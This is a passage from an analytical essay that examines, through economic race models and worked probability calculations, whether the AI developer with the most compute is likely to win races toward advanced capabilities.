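The relationship between speed and winning also affects how fast developers choose to go. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

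In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it towards speed, which makes AGI arrive sooner and more dangerously. The proportional rule is enough to give firms more reason to pursue speed as their number grows. Suppose N identical firms have a combined speed of S. A small increase in one firm's speed raises its chance of winning by (1 − 1/N)/S per unit. A single firm gains nothing, because it would win anyway. With two firms the gain is 0.5/S, and with ten it is 0.9/S. For other values of the decisiveness exponent, r, the gain is r times as large, so at r = 2 firms would have twice as much reason to put another unit of resources into speed.

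Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it raises the risk.

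When firms can use compute for safety instead of speed, compute share is no longer the right measure of a firm's chance of winning, even if that chance is proportional to the compute it uses for speed. If one developer had twice its rival's compute but used half of it for safety, while the rival used none for safety, the two would search equally fast and each would win half the time.

Other economists apply similar formulas to technology levels and arrival times. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) uses a formula in the tradition of Tullock's in its leading example to divide profits between two firms according to how advanced their technology is, so a firm can earn a share of the prize without winning all of it. Gan makes the chance of winning the commercial prize depend on how many months apart the labs arrive. In that model, halving the share of compute that a lab puts into research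 delays its arrival from 18 months to about 22. At Gan's baseline setting, a lab that arrives four months before its only rival wins the prize about 58 percent of the time.

Gan chose that setting so that three racing labs would each decide to put half their compute into research. The choice rests on an assumption about how labs behave, not on data about who wins such races. The popularity of these formulas among economists is therefore weak evidence for the proportional rule, or for any other value of r.

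## The case that the largest developer wins more often than its share

In memoryless search, a developer that has worked for a year without success is no closer to its goal than on its first day. In AI research, progress probably accumulates, because developers keep their code and data, learn from failed experiments, and build each model with methods that worked for the last one. If so, one lucky find takes a slower developer only part of the way to the target, so it needs several to win.

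The size of the effect depends on how progress accumulates. The calculations below use the same two developers, one with twice the compute of the other, and still assume that doubling compute doubles search speed.

### Several breakthroughs in a row

Suppose the target requires m breakthroughs, which each developer has to make for itself, one after another. The search for each breakthrough is memoryless, with the usual hazard rates of 2 a year for the larger developer and 1 a year for the smaller. Whatever has happened so far, the larger developer has a 2/3 chance of making the next breakthrough in the race. The race is therefore like a series of games in which the larger developer has a 2/3 chance of winning each game, and the first to win m games wins the series.

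With m = 3, the larger developer can win the series by three different scores.

- It wins 3–0 with probability (2/3)³ = 24/81.
- It wins 3–1 with probability 3 × (2/3)³ × (1/3) = 24/81. The factor of 3 is there because the smaller developer's one breakthrough can come first, second or third. It can't come last, since the race would already be over.
- It wins 3–2 with probability 6 × (2/3)³ × (1/3)² = 16/81, because there are six ways to place the smaller developer's two breakthroughs among the first four.

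The total is 64/81, or 79 percent. The same method gives 86 percent for m = 5 and 94 percent for m = 10. Each developer's total time is the sum of m separate waits, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many waits.

The result holds only if developers keep their breakthroughs to themselves. If the smaller developer could copy each one immediately, the two would be level after every step, and only the last breakthrough would matter. The larger developer would again win 67 percent of races, however many steps there were.

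### Work that brings success closer

Nobody can count the breakthroughs that lie between today's AI and some future capability. The Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts that wear out, describes accumulation without any need to count steps. Let W be the amount of work a developer has to do before it succeeds, and let the chance that W exceeds some amount w be

e^(−(w/a)^k).

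Here a sets the typical amount of work, and k is the *accumulation exponent*. When k = 1, the distribution is exponential, as in memoryless search. When k is higher, past work makes each further unit of work more likely to succeed.

A developer with search speed s_i has done s_i t units of work by time t, so the chance that it is still searching is e^(−(s_i t/a)^k). Its hazard rate is the rate at which the exponent grows:

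k × s_i^k × t^(k−1) / a^k.

With k = 2, a developer that has searched for twice as long is twice as likely to succeed in the next day. With k = 4, it is eight times as likely. Dividing one developer's hazard rate by the other's removes k, t and a, and leaves (s_1/s_2)^k at every moment of the race. When the ratio of hazard rates is constant, it equals the odds of winning, so

odds of winning = (s_1/s_2)^k.

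A developer that is twice as fast as its rival wins 67 percent of the time when k = 1 (odds of 2 to 1), 80 percent when k = 2 (4 to 1) and 94 percent when k = 4 (16 to 1). The decisiveness exponent r equals k here only because speed is proportional to compute. If speed rises less than proportionally with compute, r is lower than k.

### Working through a list

In the earlier example, where each developer opened boxes in its own random order, the larger developer won 75 percent of the time, which a short calculation confirms. Half the time, the prize is in the second half of the smaller developer's list, and the larger developer finds it first because it finishes its whole list before the smaller one gets that far. The other half of the time, each developer would find the prize at a random moment in the first six months, so each is equally likely to find it first. The larger developer therefore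 wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

By the same reasoning, a developer that is R times as fast as its rival wins with probability 1 − 1/(2R). At ten times the speed, it wins 95 percent of races, compared with 91 percent under the proportional rule. Accumulation has a mild effect here, because crossing out a few items early hardly improves the odds for the rest.

(If both searched in the same order, the larger one would always win, but because they would share the same luck and not because of accumulation.)

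The table gives the results for developers whose luck is independent. The middle column shows how much one developer's finishing time varies, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average.

| How progress accumulates | Variation in finishing time | Larger developer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless (m = 1 or k = 1) | 100% | 67% |
| List in random order | 58% | 75% |
| 3 breakthroughs | 58% | 79% |
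| Weibull, k = 2 | 52% | 80% |
| 5 breakthroughs | 45% | 86% |
| 10 breakthroughs | 32% | 94% |
| Weibull, k = 4 | 28% | 94% |

How work accumulates matters less than how unpredictable it leaves the finishing time. We can therefore judge whether k is high for AI by asking how well a developer could predict the work its next advance will take.

### Predictable training and head starts

Some of that work is very predictable. Language models' errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as training compute increases. A developer can fit the curve to small training runs and forecast the result of a large one. The board-game models of Jones and of Neumann and Gros improved with compute in a similarly regular way.

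If a capability required a roughly known amount of training, a developer with twice its rival's compute would win every race unless luck could change the amount of work by more than a third, as with the two miners training a model. (At exactly a third, the larger developer's worst case and the smaller one's best case both take 2/3 of the smaller one's typical time.) Predictable scaling is therefore the best argument for a high k.

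But a scaling law predicts a model's average error, and the error at which a particular capability will appear is harder to predict. The law also applies only to a known method, and developers use most of their R&D compute to find out which methods work.

A race that combines memoryless search with predictable training gives an intermediate answer. Suppose each developer must first find a new method by search, at the usual rates, and then train a model with it. If training takes the larger developer six weeks and the smaller one three months, the larger developer wins 74 percent of the time. If training takes the larger developer six months and the smaller one a year, the larger developer wins 88 percent of the time. Predictable training therefore makes a large difference only if it takes up a large part of the race.

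A head start also matters more when progress accumulates. In the race to three breakthroughs, starting with one breakthrough raises the larger developer's chance of winning from 79 percent to 89 percent. If the smaller developer has that head start instead, the larger one's chance falls to 59 percent. A developer's share of compute does not account for head starts, and the developer with the most compute is not necessarily the one ahead.

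### Models in which small leads decide the race

Some models of AI races leave no room for luck once the race begins. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Compute would be one of those resources.

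If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and the size of its lead affects only how safely it does so. Suppose each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team with a lead of 1 can take every precaution and still win. If its lead is only 0.1, it sets its safety at 0.1, because taking more precautions could let a more reckless rival win. That leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

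Armstrong and colleagues wanted to study the danger of a race, and a rule under which the highest score wins kept the mathematics simple. They offered no evidence that AI development works this way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, call the rule a strong assumption and replace it with a logistic curve, in which the side with better performance wins with probability

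1 / (1 + e^(−d × lead)).

The parameter d measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the better side wins 52 percent of the time if d = 1, 73 percent if d = 10 and 99 percent if d = 50. As d grows without limit, any lead becomes enough to win, as in the earlier model. If we measure performance as the logarithm of compute, we get the familiar formula, in which the odds of winning equal the compute ratio raised to the power d, so d is the decisiveness exponent r.

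Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works. On this view, much of the disagreement about AI is about whether the next important capability will come from enlarging and refining current systems or will need something new.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the US government to forecast how long the remaining work would take, and they infer that the race had become more decisive. AI could follow the same pattern. A developer's compute share might be a reasonable estimate of its chance of winning while a capability is still far off, but underestimate the largest developer's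 chance once everyone knows what remains to be done.

They admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they give no value for AI. In their model, a more decisive race usually leads both sides to take fewer precautions.

### How rivals respond to a lead

So far we have assumed that both developers work at a steady speed until one wins. Real developers watch each other and can change their plans. A developer that falls behind might give up, which would help the leader, or it might try harder.

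Early models of patent races suggested that a firm that falls behind may give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes drive its rivals out. A firm that expects to lose has no reason to keep paying for research, so it stops at once. The result depends on whether the firm behind can "leapfrog" its rival and take the lead. They counted a firm as behind if its expected time until discovery was longer than its rival's.

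By that measure, the larger developer leads a race to three breakthroughs from the start, with 18 months of expected work left against the smaller one's three years. It still leads if the smaller developer makes the first breakthrough. The smaller one gets ahead only if it makes the first two, which has a one in nine chance. If it had no chance of leapfrogging, it would not enter the race, and the larger developer would win every time.

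Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Harris and Vickers (1987) added uncertainty about research in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In the paper's main model, the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. The follower can stay in these races through luck, but it tends to fall further behind.

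Discouragement helps whichever developer is ahead, and that is not always the larger one. If the smaller developer gives up when its rival makes the first of the three breakthroughs, but the larger one never gives up, the larger developer's win rate rises from 79 to 86 percent. If either developer would give up when its rival makes the first breakthrough, that breakthrough decides the race. The larger developer then wins only 67 percent of the time, so discouragement can cancel the whole effect of accumulation.

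Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached a different conclusion about effort. In his model, two firms are identical except for how much they know at the start. A firm's hazard rate is

λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current research effort and z is its stock of knowledge from past research. The constants λ and γ say how much each contributes, and ψ says whether additional knowledge becomes more or less useful as the stock grows. Knowledge also fades, by 20 percent a year in the main examples.

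When ψ = 1, so that every unit of knowledge is equally useful, the follower always spends more on research than the leader. The leader can spend less because its past work already gives it a good chance of success. Doraszelski calls this the *pure knowledge effect*. In one example, the leader starts with 1.5 times the knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. If the discovery comes immediately, there is an 86 percent chance that the leader made it. But the follower works harder throughout and the leader lets its knowledge run down, so the leader wins the whole race only about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a memoryless race.

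The models give different results because their assumptions about past work differ. In the races with stages, finishing a stage brings the prize nearer and makes the next stage more worthwhile, but a firm that then stops working has no chance of finishing. In Doraszelski's model, a firm's past work keeps giving it a chance of success even if it stops working, so the leader can reduce its effort.

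AI development seems closer to the races with stages in this respect, because a developer that switched off its research chips would be unlikely to discover much from last year's experiments. Doraszelski himself notes that if past research helped only in combination with current research, the leader would again tend to pull away.

His result also weakens in the case that most resembles a high k. When ψ = 2, each unit of knowledge is more useful than the one before, and the follower may spend less than the leader at first, matching its spending only after learning enough. He solved the model for 1,458 combinations of settings, half with ψ = 2. In that half, the follower outspent the leader at every stage of knowledge in only 13 percent of combinations. The knowledge gap still shrank throughout in 68 percent, partly because the firm with more knowledge also has more to forget.

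Doraszelski cites some evidence that favours the laggard. In studies of high-end computers and disk drives, the firms that had fallen behind tried hardest to innovate. To do the same, an AI developer has to obtain more chips, which takes time and a great deal of money. SpaceX agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic. A discouraged laggard might do that, but so might a company that was offered a good price.

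A laggard that knows it is behind can also change its method, so a leader keeps slightly more of its advantage by hiding its progress. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two equally matched firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster new one. Suppose that, on average, developing the product takes a year with the old technology, while finding the new one takes six months and developing the product with it takes three more. At first, both firms should look for the new technology. Once one of them has found it, the other's chance of winning is 1/6 if it keeps looking and 1/5 if it switches to the old technology, so it should switch if it knows about the breakthrough. AI developers can often hide a breakthrough by using a new model internally before they release it.

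### Leads that reinforce themselves

A lead may also grow because success provides the means for more success. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models this for two countries or groups of countries that use AGI to compete with each other. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the income gap keeps widening by itself and the follower can't close it on any timescale that matters.

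The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but feedback can outweigh this and widen the gap. Better AI may speed up AI research, so that a gap in quality grows by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Wider use may produce data and experience that improve the AI, which is then used more widely. A richer leader can also buy more hardware, run more AI, learn more from running it and become richer still.

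The second of these loops needs little feedback to widen a lead. Suppose, ignoring hardware limits, that the gaps in quality and use would each shrink at a rate of 20 percent a year if they did not affect each other. Let β be the yearly effect of the gap in use on the gap in quality, and ρ the effect in the other direction. Both gaps grow without limit if β × ρ is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, so values just above 0.2 for both are enough.

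Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most settings at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a temporary advantage that started to fade after 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

The two sides were converging in 21 percent of all runs. In another 28 percent, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income after 20 years averaged about 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. A longer initial advantage hardly changed how often the sides converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month advantage to 62 percent with a two-year one.

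These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. The rate at which the gap in AI quality grew or shrank by itself was equally likely to be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so by design about 62.5 percent of all runs had a self-widening gap. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82, or about 5 percent, reached one.

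The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress several times faster, then assumed that half of that progress counts towards quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives about 0.53 a year. That figure is the speed at which the leader would pull away, but the model uses it as the rate at which an existing gap compounds. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

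Sytsma presents the results as a description of economic forces, not a forecast. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that both sides can use it reliably, and it leaves out alliances and political responses. It also assumes that the follower doesn't try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that changing this would make some of the unlimited gaps very large but finite. The main limit for the question of who wins is that one side starts with every advantage and luck plays no part afterwards. The model can therefore show how a lead might last, but not how often the largest developer gets one.

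Whether reinforcement raises the larger developer's chance of winning depends on what is reinforced, and reinforcing compute does raise it. Suppose that in the simple memoryless race, extra income lets the larger developer double its speed after four months, from twice its rival's speed to four times. Its chance of winning rises from 67 to 72 percent.

If breakthroughs are what speed up research, reinforcement can make the larger developer win less often. In the race to three breakthroughs, it wins 79 percent of the time without reinforcement, 78 percent if each breakthrough makes its finder 50 percent faster, and 75 percent if each breakthrough triples its finder's speed. The speedup helps whichever developer makes the first breakthrough, and a third of the time that is the smaller one.

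## The case that the largest developer wins less often than its share

Nearly all the win rates so far are based on the assumptions that twice the compute makes a developer search twice as fast and that each developer builds only on its own discoveries. The larger developer wins less often if extra chips add less and less speed, or if the smaller developer can build on its rival's work.

### When twice the compute buys less than twice the speed

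The *research elasticity*, ε, is the percentage rise in search speed from one percent more compute. If ε is the same at every scale, a developer with compute c_i has a search speed proportional to c_i^ε. Gan assumes ε = 0.5, so a developer needs four times the compute to double its search speed.

In memoryless search, each developer's chance of winning is its share of the combined search speed, which is now

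c_i^ε / Σc_j^ε.

With ε = 0.5, a developer with twice its rival's compute is about 1.41 times as fast and wins 59 percent of the time. With ten times the compute, it wins 76 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent under the proportional rule.

The simplest of several reasons to expect ε to be below 1 is that parallel experiments repeat each other. A company that doubles everything in its factory can at least make twice as many of the same goods. But as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, two research teams that do the same work produce little more than one, because a second copy of an idea is mostly worthless.

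Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and each experiment tests one of them at random. A developer that runs 100 experiments will test about 63 different ideas, and one that runs 200 will test about 87. With twice the compute, a developer tests only 1.37 times as many ideas, so ε is about 0.45. A well-organised developer would assign ideas to avoid exact repeats, but two different experiments can still produce much the same information.

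Some steps also have to happen in sequence. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier calculations, and researchers often need one experiment's result before they can design the next. Suppose half the time the smaller developer spends on a project shrinks in proportion to compute, and the other half doesn't shrink at all. With twice the compute, the larger developer then takes 75 percent as long, so it is 1.33 times as fast. With ten times the compute it would be only 1.82 times as fast, and no amount of compute could make it more than twice as fast. So ε falls as compute grows. Trammell criticises the standard growth models because they imply that enough research effort could speed up progress by any amount.

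Researchers may be scarce too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and a developer's AI systems supply as much labour as its human staff. If the developer doubles the compute that runs those systems and keeps the same staff, its research output rises by 36 percent under Tadepalli's central estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another. If the AI systems already supplied ten times as much labour as the staff, the same doubling would add only 11 percent, because the tasks that only people can do would limit output.

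This argument depends on whether the larger developer also has more researchers. In Tadepalli's model, a developer with twice the compute and twice the researchers produces twice the research output, so only duplication can keep ε below 1. Large developers can afford large staffs, so an argument that holds staff fixed may understate their advantage.

The compute needed for each experiment can also grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case in which the useful experiments are those close to the scale of the latest models. The number a developer can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute for a full training run. If the larger developer uses twice as much compute for both, it can run no more of these experiments than its rival. It still has the advantage of a bigger model, but its search for better methods goes no faster.

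Ideas also get harder to find, but like the other shared difficulties discussed earlier, this slows both developers alike and leaves ε unchanged.

The value of ε can also change over time. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more compute at once.

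### How diminishing returns and accumulation can cancel out

When progress builds up as in the Weibull model of the previous section, the odds of winning are the ratio of search speeds raised to the power k, the accumulation exponent. Replacing each speed with compute to the power ε gives

odds of winning = (c_1/c_2)^(kε),

so the decisiveness exponent is r = kε. The table shows how often a developer with twice its rival's compute wins.

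| | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 54% | 59% | 67% |
| k = 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| k = 4 | 67% | 80% | 94% |

With ε = 0.5 and k = 2, the larger developer is 1.41 times as fast, and accumulation squares this ratio, giving odds of exactly 2 to 1. The proportional rule then holds for any ratio of compute, even though search is not memoryless and speed is not proportional to compute. So if developers turned out to win in proportion to their compute, we could not conclude that past effort is useless in AI research.

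The race to three breakthroughs gives nearly the same result. The larger developer wins 79 percent of these races when ε = 1, but 66 percent when ε = 0.5.

Compute share can therefore remain a good estimate of the chance of winning even if progress builds up and extra chips add little. That would be a coincidence, though, because nothing about AI research forces k and ε to multiply to 1.

Knowing that r = 1 also wouldn't show how much sooner a race would end if every developer had more compute. Suppose both developers double their compute, which doesn't change either one's chance of winning. The average race takes half as long if k = 1 and ε = 1, but is only 29 percent shorter if k = 2 and ε = 0.5. A government that wanted to know how much restricting everyone's chips would delay a capability would need to know ε, which can't be estimated from win rates alone.

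### When rivals can use each other's progress

A developer may also benefit from spillovers, through published papers, for instance, or employees who change jobs. Let φ be the fraction of a rival's progress that a developer can use. If speed is proportional to compute, two developers have effective speeds of

c_1 + φc_2 and c_2 + φc_1.

When φ = 0.5, the larger developer's effective speed is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and the smaller one's is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The larger one wins 2.5/4.5, or 56 percent, of races. When φ = 1, both have an effective speed of 3, and each wins half the time.

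The smaller developer gains more because it has more to borrow. Borrowing matters more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer with 2 units of compute faces four others with 1 unit each. It has a third of the compute, but if φ = 0.5 it wins 22 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent it would get if all five had equal compute.

Economists have used this formula for decades. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) applied it to two firms whose research lowers their production costs. Each firm's cost per unit falls by the amount of its own research plus a fraction of its rival's. The model also has diminishing returns, because doubling the research quadruples its cost. This amounts to ε = 0.5 for money.

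The two mechanisms reinforce each other. With ε = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, the developers' effective speeds are in the ratio 1.91 to 1.71, and the larger developer wins 53 percent of memoryless races. Raising that back to 67 percent would require a k of about 6.

The spillover formula is a simplification, and it may exaggerate how much spillovers reduce the larger developer's chance of winning. In strictly memoryless search, a rival has no partial progress to copy. In the race to three breakthroughs, the larger developer still wins 67 percent of the time when its rival can copy each breakthrough immediately, while the formula gives 50 percent for φ = 1.

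If rivals can copy only finished breakthroughs, spillovers cancel the effect of accumulation, and the larger developer wins less often than its share only if returns diminish. For it to fall below its share when ε = 1, rivals must also be able to use its unfinished work on the final step. Developers have good reason to guard that work, so a high φ seems more plausible for general methods than for the last stage of a race.

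In Gan's model of ideal open source, every lab publishes all its findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and finish at the same time. Each of N labs then has a 1/N chance of winning the commercial prize, however much research it does, so they all slow down their research. Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, which gives the publishing lab a head start, and that labs keep some of their research private.

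A leader's work may even make its rival's less effective, which would make φ negative in the formula. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) argues that this can happen when spillovers are limited, while substantial spillovers have the opposite effect. With φ = −0.25, the effective speeds are 1.75 and 0.5, and the larger developer wins 78 percent of the time.

### The argument that small developers will catch up

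Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a broader argument from diminishing returns in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a rich one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. They conclude that the rich developer's models will eventually be only slightly better.

Their argument uses a scaling law for *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. (Lower is better.) With training compute C, measured in operations, the loss is

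L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can reduce the 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Doubling C shrinks the first term by about 10 percent, and halving that term takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Everyone benefits from both. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending, and the rich developer's grows 14-fold. At $1,000, the first term of the formula is about 0.85. After t years, the gap between their losses is roughly

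0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t).

The gap is zero at the start, when both spend the same. It grows to 0.12 after one year and peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three. By then the rich developer has removed most of the loss it can, while the meek one still has plenty of room to improve. After ten years the gap falls to 0.09, even though the rich developer is spending about $340 million on training and its rival still only $1,000. With an older scaling law that has a smaller exponent, the peak comes at about ten years, but the gap still closes eventually.

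The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every developer benefits from better algorithms. If rich developers kept their methods secret, the meek one would catch up more slowly. The law also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own generated data or by trial and error, which can acquire skills that the text does not contain.

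They also compared actual models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the scores of the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) had rapidly approached those of the best models at any price. A comparison by model size was inconclusive. Neither comparison is much evidence about small developers, because a large developer can also sell a cheap model.

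### Why the choice of measure matters

A year later, several of the same researchers corrected the conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, because both developers approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap may persist or grow.

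Two measures of the same models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of the steps in a task right and another gets 99.9 percent. Their scores are less than one point apart. But if a task fails as soon as any step does, the weaker model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while the stronger one has the same chance with about 690. This difference matters greatly for long projects, though a user who needs only single steps will hardly notice it.

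For measures without a limit, Fogelson and colleagues found that the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A number's base-10 logarithm is roughly its number of digits, so log log C grows very slowly, rising by 1 only when C has ten times as many digits.

Growth like log log C is the boundary because the rich developer's compute gains digits at a constant multiple of the meek developer's rate, about 1.9 times in the example above. The ratio of their digit counts settles at that multiple, and taking the logarithm turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. If a measure grows like log log C, the gap between the developers therefore settles at a fixed size. If it grows more slowly, the gap disappears, given a condition that rules out erratic growth. If it grows like log C, which is much faster, the gap widens forever.

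If two developers' compute stays in the ratio 2 to 1, the boundary is instead log C, because doubling compute adds the same amount to log C at any scale. If Elo ratings rose with log C, the larger developer would stay a fixed number of points ahead, and its chance of winning a game would not change.

Chess illustrates both kinds of measure. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power doesn't improve a program's results against people, but it can still matter when two programs play each other.

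### Whether a shrinking lead still wins a race

In a race to a fixed capability, only the order of arrival counts, and a narrowing gap in quality does not change that order. If performance depends only on effective compute, the model with more of it is ahead on every measure, whether or not performance has a limit. Fogelson and colleagues describe a meek developer that follows the rich developer's path at about 55 percent of its speed. Ten years after an equal start, the meek developer has reached the point the rich one passed four and a half years earlier. After twenty years, it is nine years behind, even though the gap in test scores could have been closing throughout.

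If the larger developer keeps twice the compute of the smaller one, the time lag between them stays constant. If both developers' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the smaller one needs about three months to reach the larger one's current level. If their budgets stopped growing and only the shared improvements continued, it would need about six months.

Without luck, a larger developer with a three-month lead would win every race. If each developer's arrival date instead varies around its expected value in a bell curve, the larger developer arrives first 98 percent of the time when the standard deviation is one month, but only 64 percent of the time when it is six months. The meek-models argument includes no information about this variation, so we cannot use it to determine which win rate is closer to the truth.

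The argument has more force when winning means having the better model on a given date. Under the scaling law, a developer with twice its rival's compute has a loss about 0.087 lower when the rival has 10^20 operations, and 0.010 lower when the rival has 10^26. Suppose the chance of winning follows the logistic curve of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with the amount of luck set so that the larger developer has a 67 percent chance at the smaller scale. At the larger scale, that chance falls to 52 percent if the amount of luck, measured in loss, stays the same, but remains 67 percent if luck shrinks in proportion to the lead.

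Small gaps also need not be hard to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the observer would need about 30 tokens for a gap of 0.087 and about 260, less than a page, for a gap of 0.010. They also acknowledge that in competitive settings small differences in performance can strongly affect who wins, as in running races.

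For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues treat winner-take-all contests as an exception to their framework. If a government awarded contracts to whichever model scored highest, the developer with the most compute would keep winning them, however small its lead became. But a buyer who only needs a good enough model could choose either developer, and would probably take the cheaper one.

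## The case that there is no single fixed prize

A developer's chance of reaching a capability first is also its chance of winning only if the first to arrive takes everything. If later arrivals also earn something, or a better model soon replaces the first one, a developer can do well without coming first in most races, or come first and gain little.

### Four kinds of prize

In the memoryless race, the larger developer arrives first 67 percent of the time. If the first to arrive takes all of a single fixed prize, the larger developer wins 67 percent of the prize on average, so the win rate alone determines its expected share.

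The prize might instead grow with the length of the lead, because a developer with no competition can charge more until its rival catches up. The lead lasts a year on average if the larger developer arrives first, since the smaller one's past effort has brought it no closer, but only six months on average if the smaller one does. If the winner earns a fixed amount for every month alone, the larger developer can expect 2/3 × 12 = 8 months of earnings and the smaller one 1/3 × 6 = 2. The larger developer therefore gets 80 percent of the expected earnings, although it wins 67 percent of races.

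A prize for second place has the opposite effect. If the first to arrive gets 70 percent of the money and the second gets 30, a larger developer with a 2/3 chance of arriving first can expect 2/3 × 70 + 1/3 × 30, or about 57 percent. If both places earned the same, each developer would get half, whatever its compute.

There may also be a sequence of prizes, as each new model overtakes the last. If the larger developer has a 67 percent chance of winning each of ten independent races with equal prizes, it can expect 67 percent of the money but has less than a 2 percent chance of winning all ten. If the "winner" is whoever takes the most prizes out of nine, the larger developer wins 86 percent of the time. Its 67 percent win rate is therefore how often it leads, which can differ from its chance of winning overall.

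When customers are slow to switch, market shares fluctuate less, but their average stays the same. Suppose a fixed fraction of all customers adopts the best model each time a new one appears. The larger developer's market share still averages 67 percent in the long run. It jumps between 0 and 100 percent if everyone switches at once, and stays mostly between 56 and 78 percent if only a tenth switch each time. Where switching is easy, market shares on any one date are a poor estimate of win rates.

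### A race that the larger developer always wins

Gan distinguishes arriving first from winning the commercial prize. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists. Gan assumes that the research elasticity is 1/2 and that every lab's compute doubles every six months. Gan also assumes that better AI speeds up research, until the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start.

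A lab that uses Gan's baseline amount of research compute, x_0, finishes in 18 months. A lab that uses a different amount, x, finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + (x_0/x)^0.5 × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The left side has this form because research speed doubles every twelve months when compute doubles every six and the elasticity is 1/2. Gan uses the equation for a lab that puts a smaller share of its compute into research, but it also applies to a lab that starts with half as much compute.

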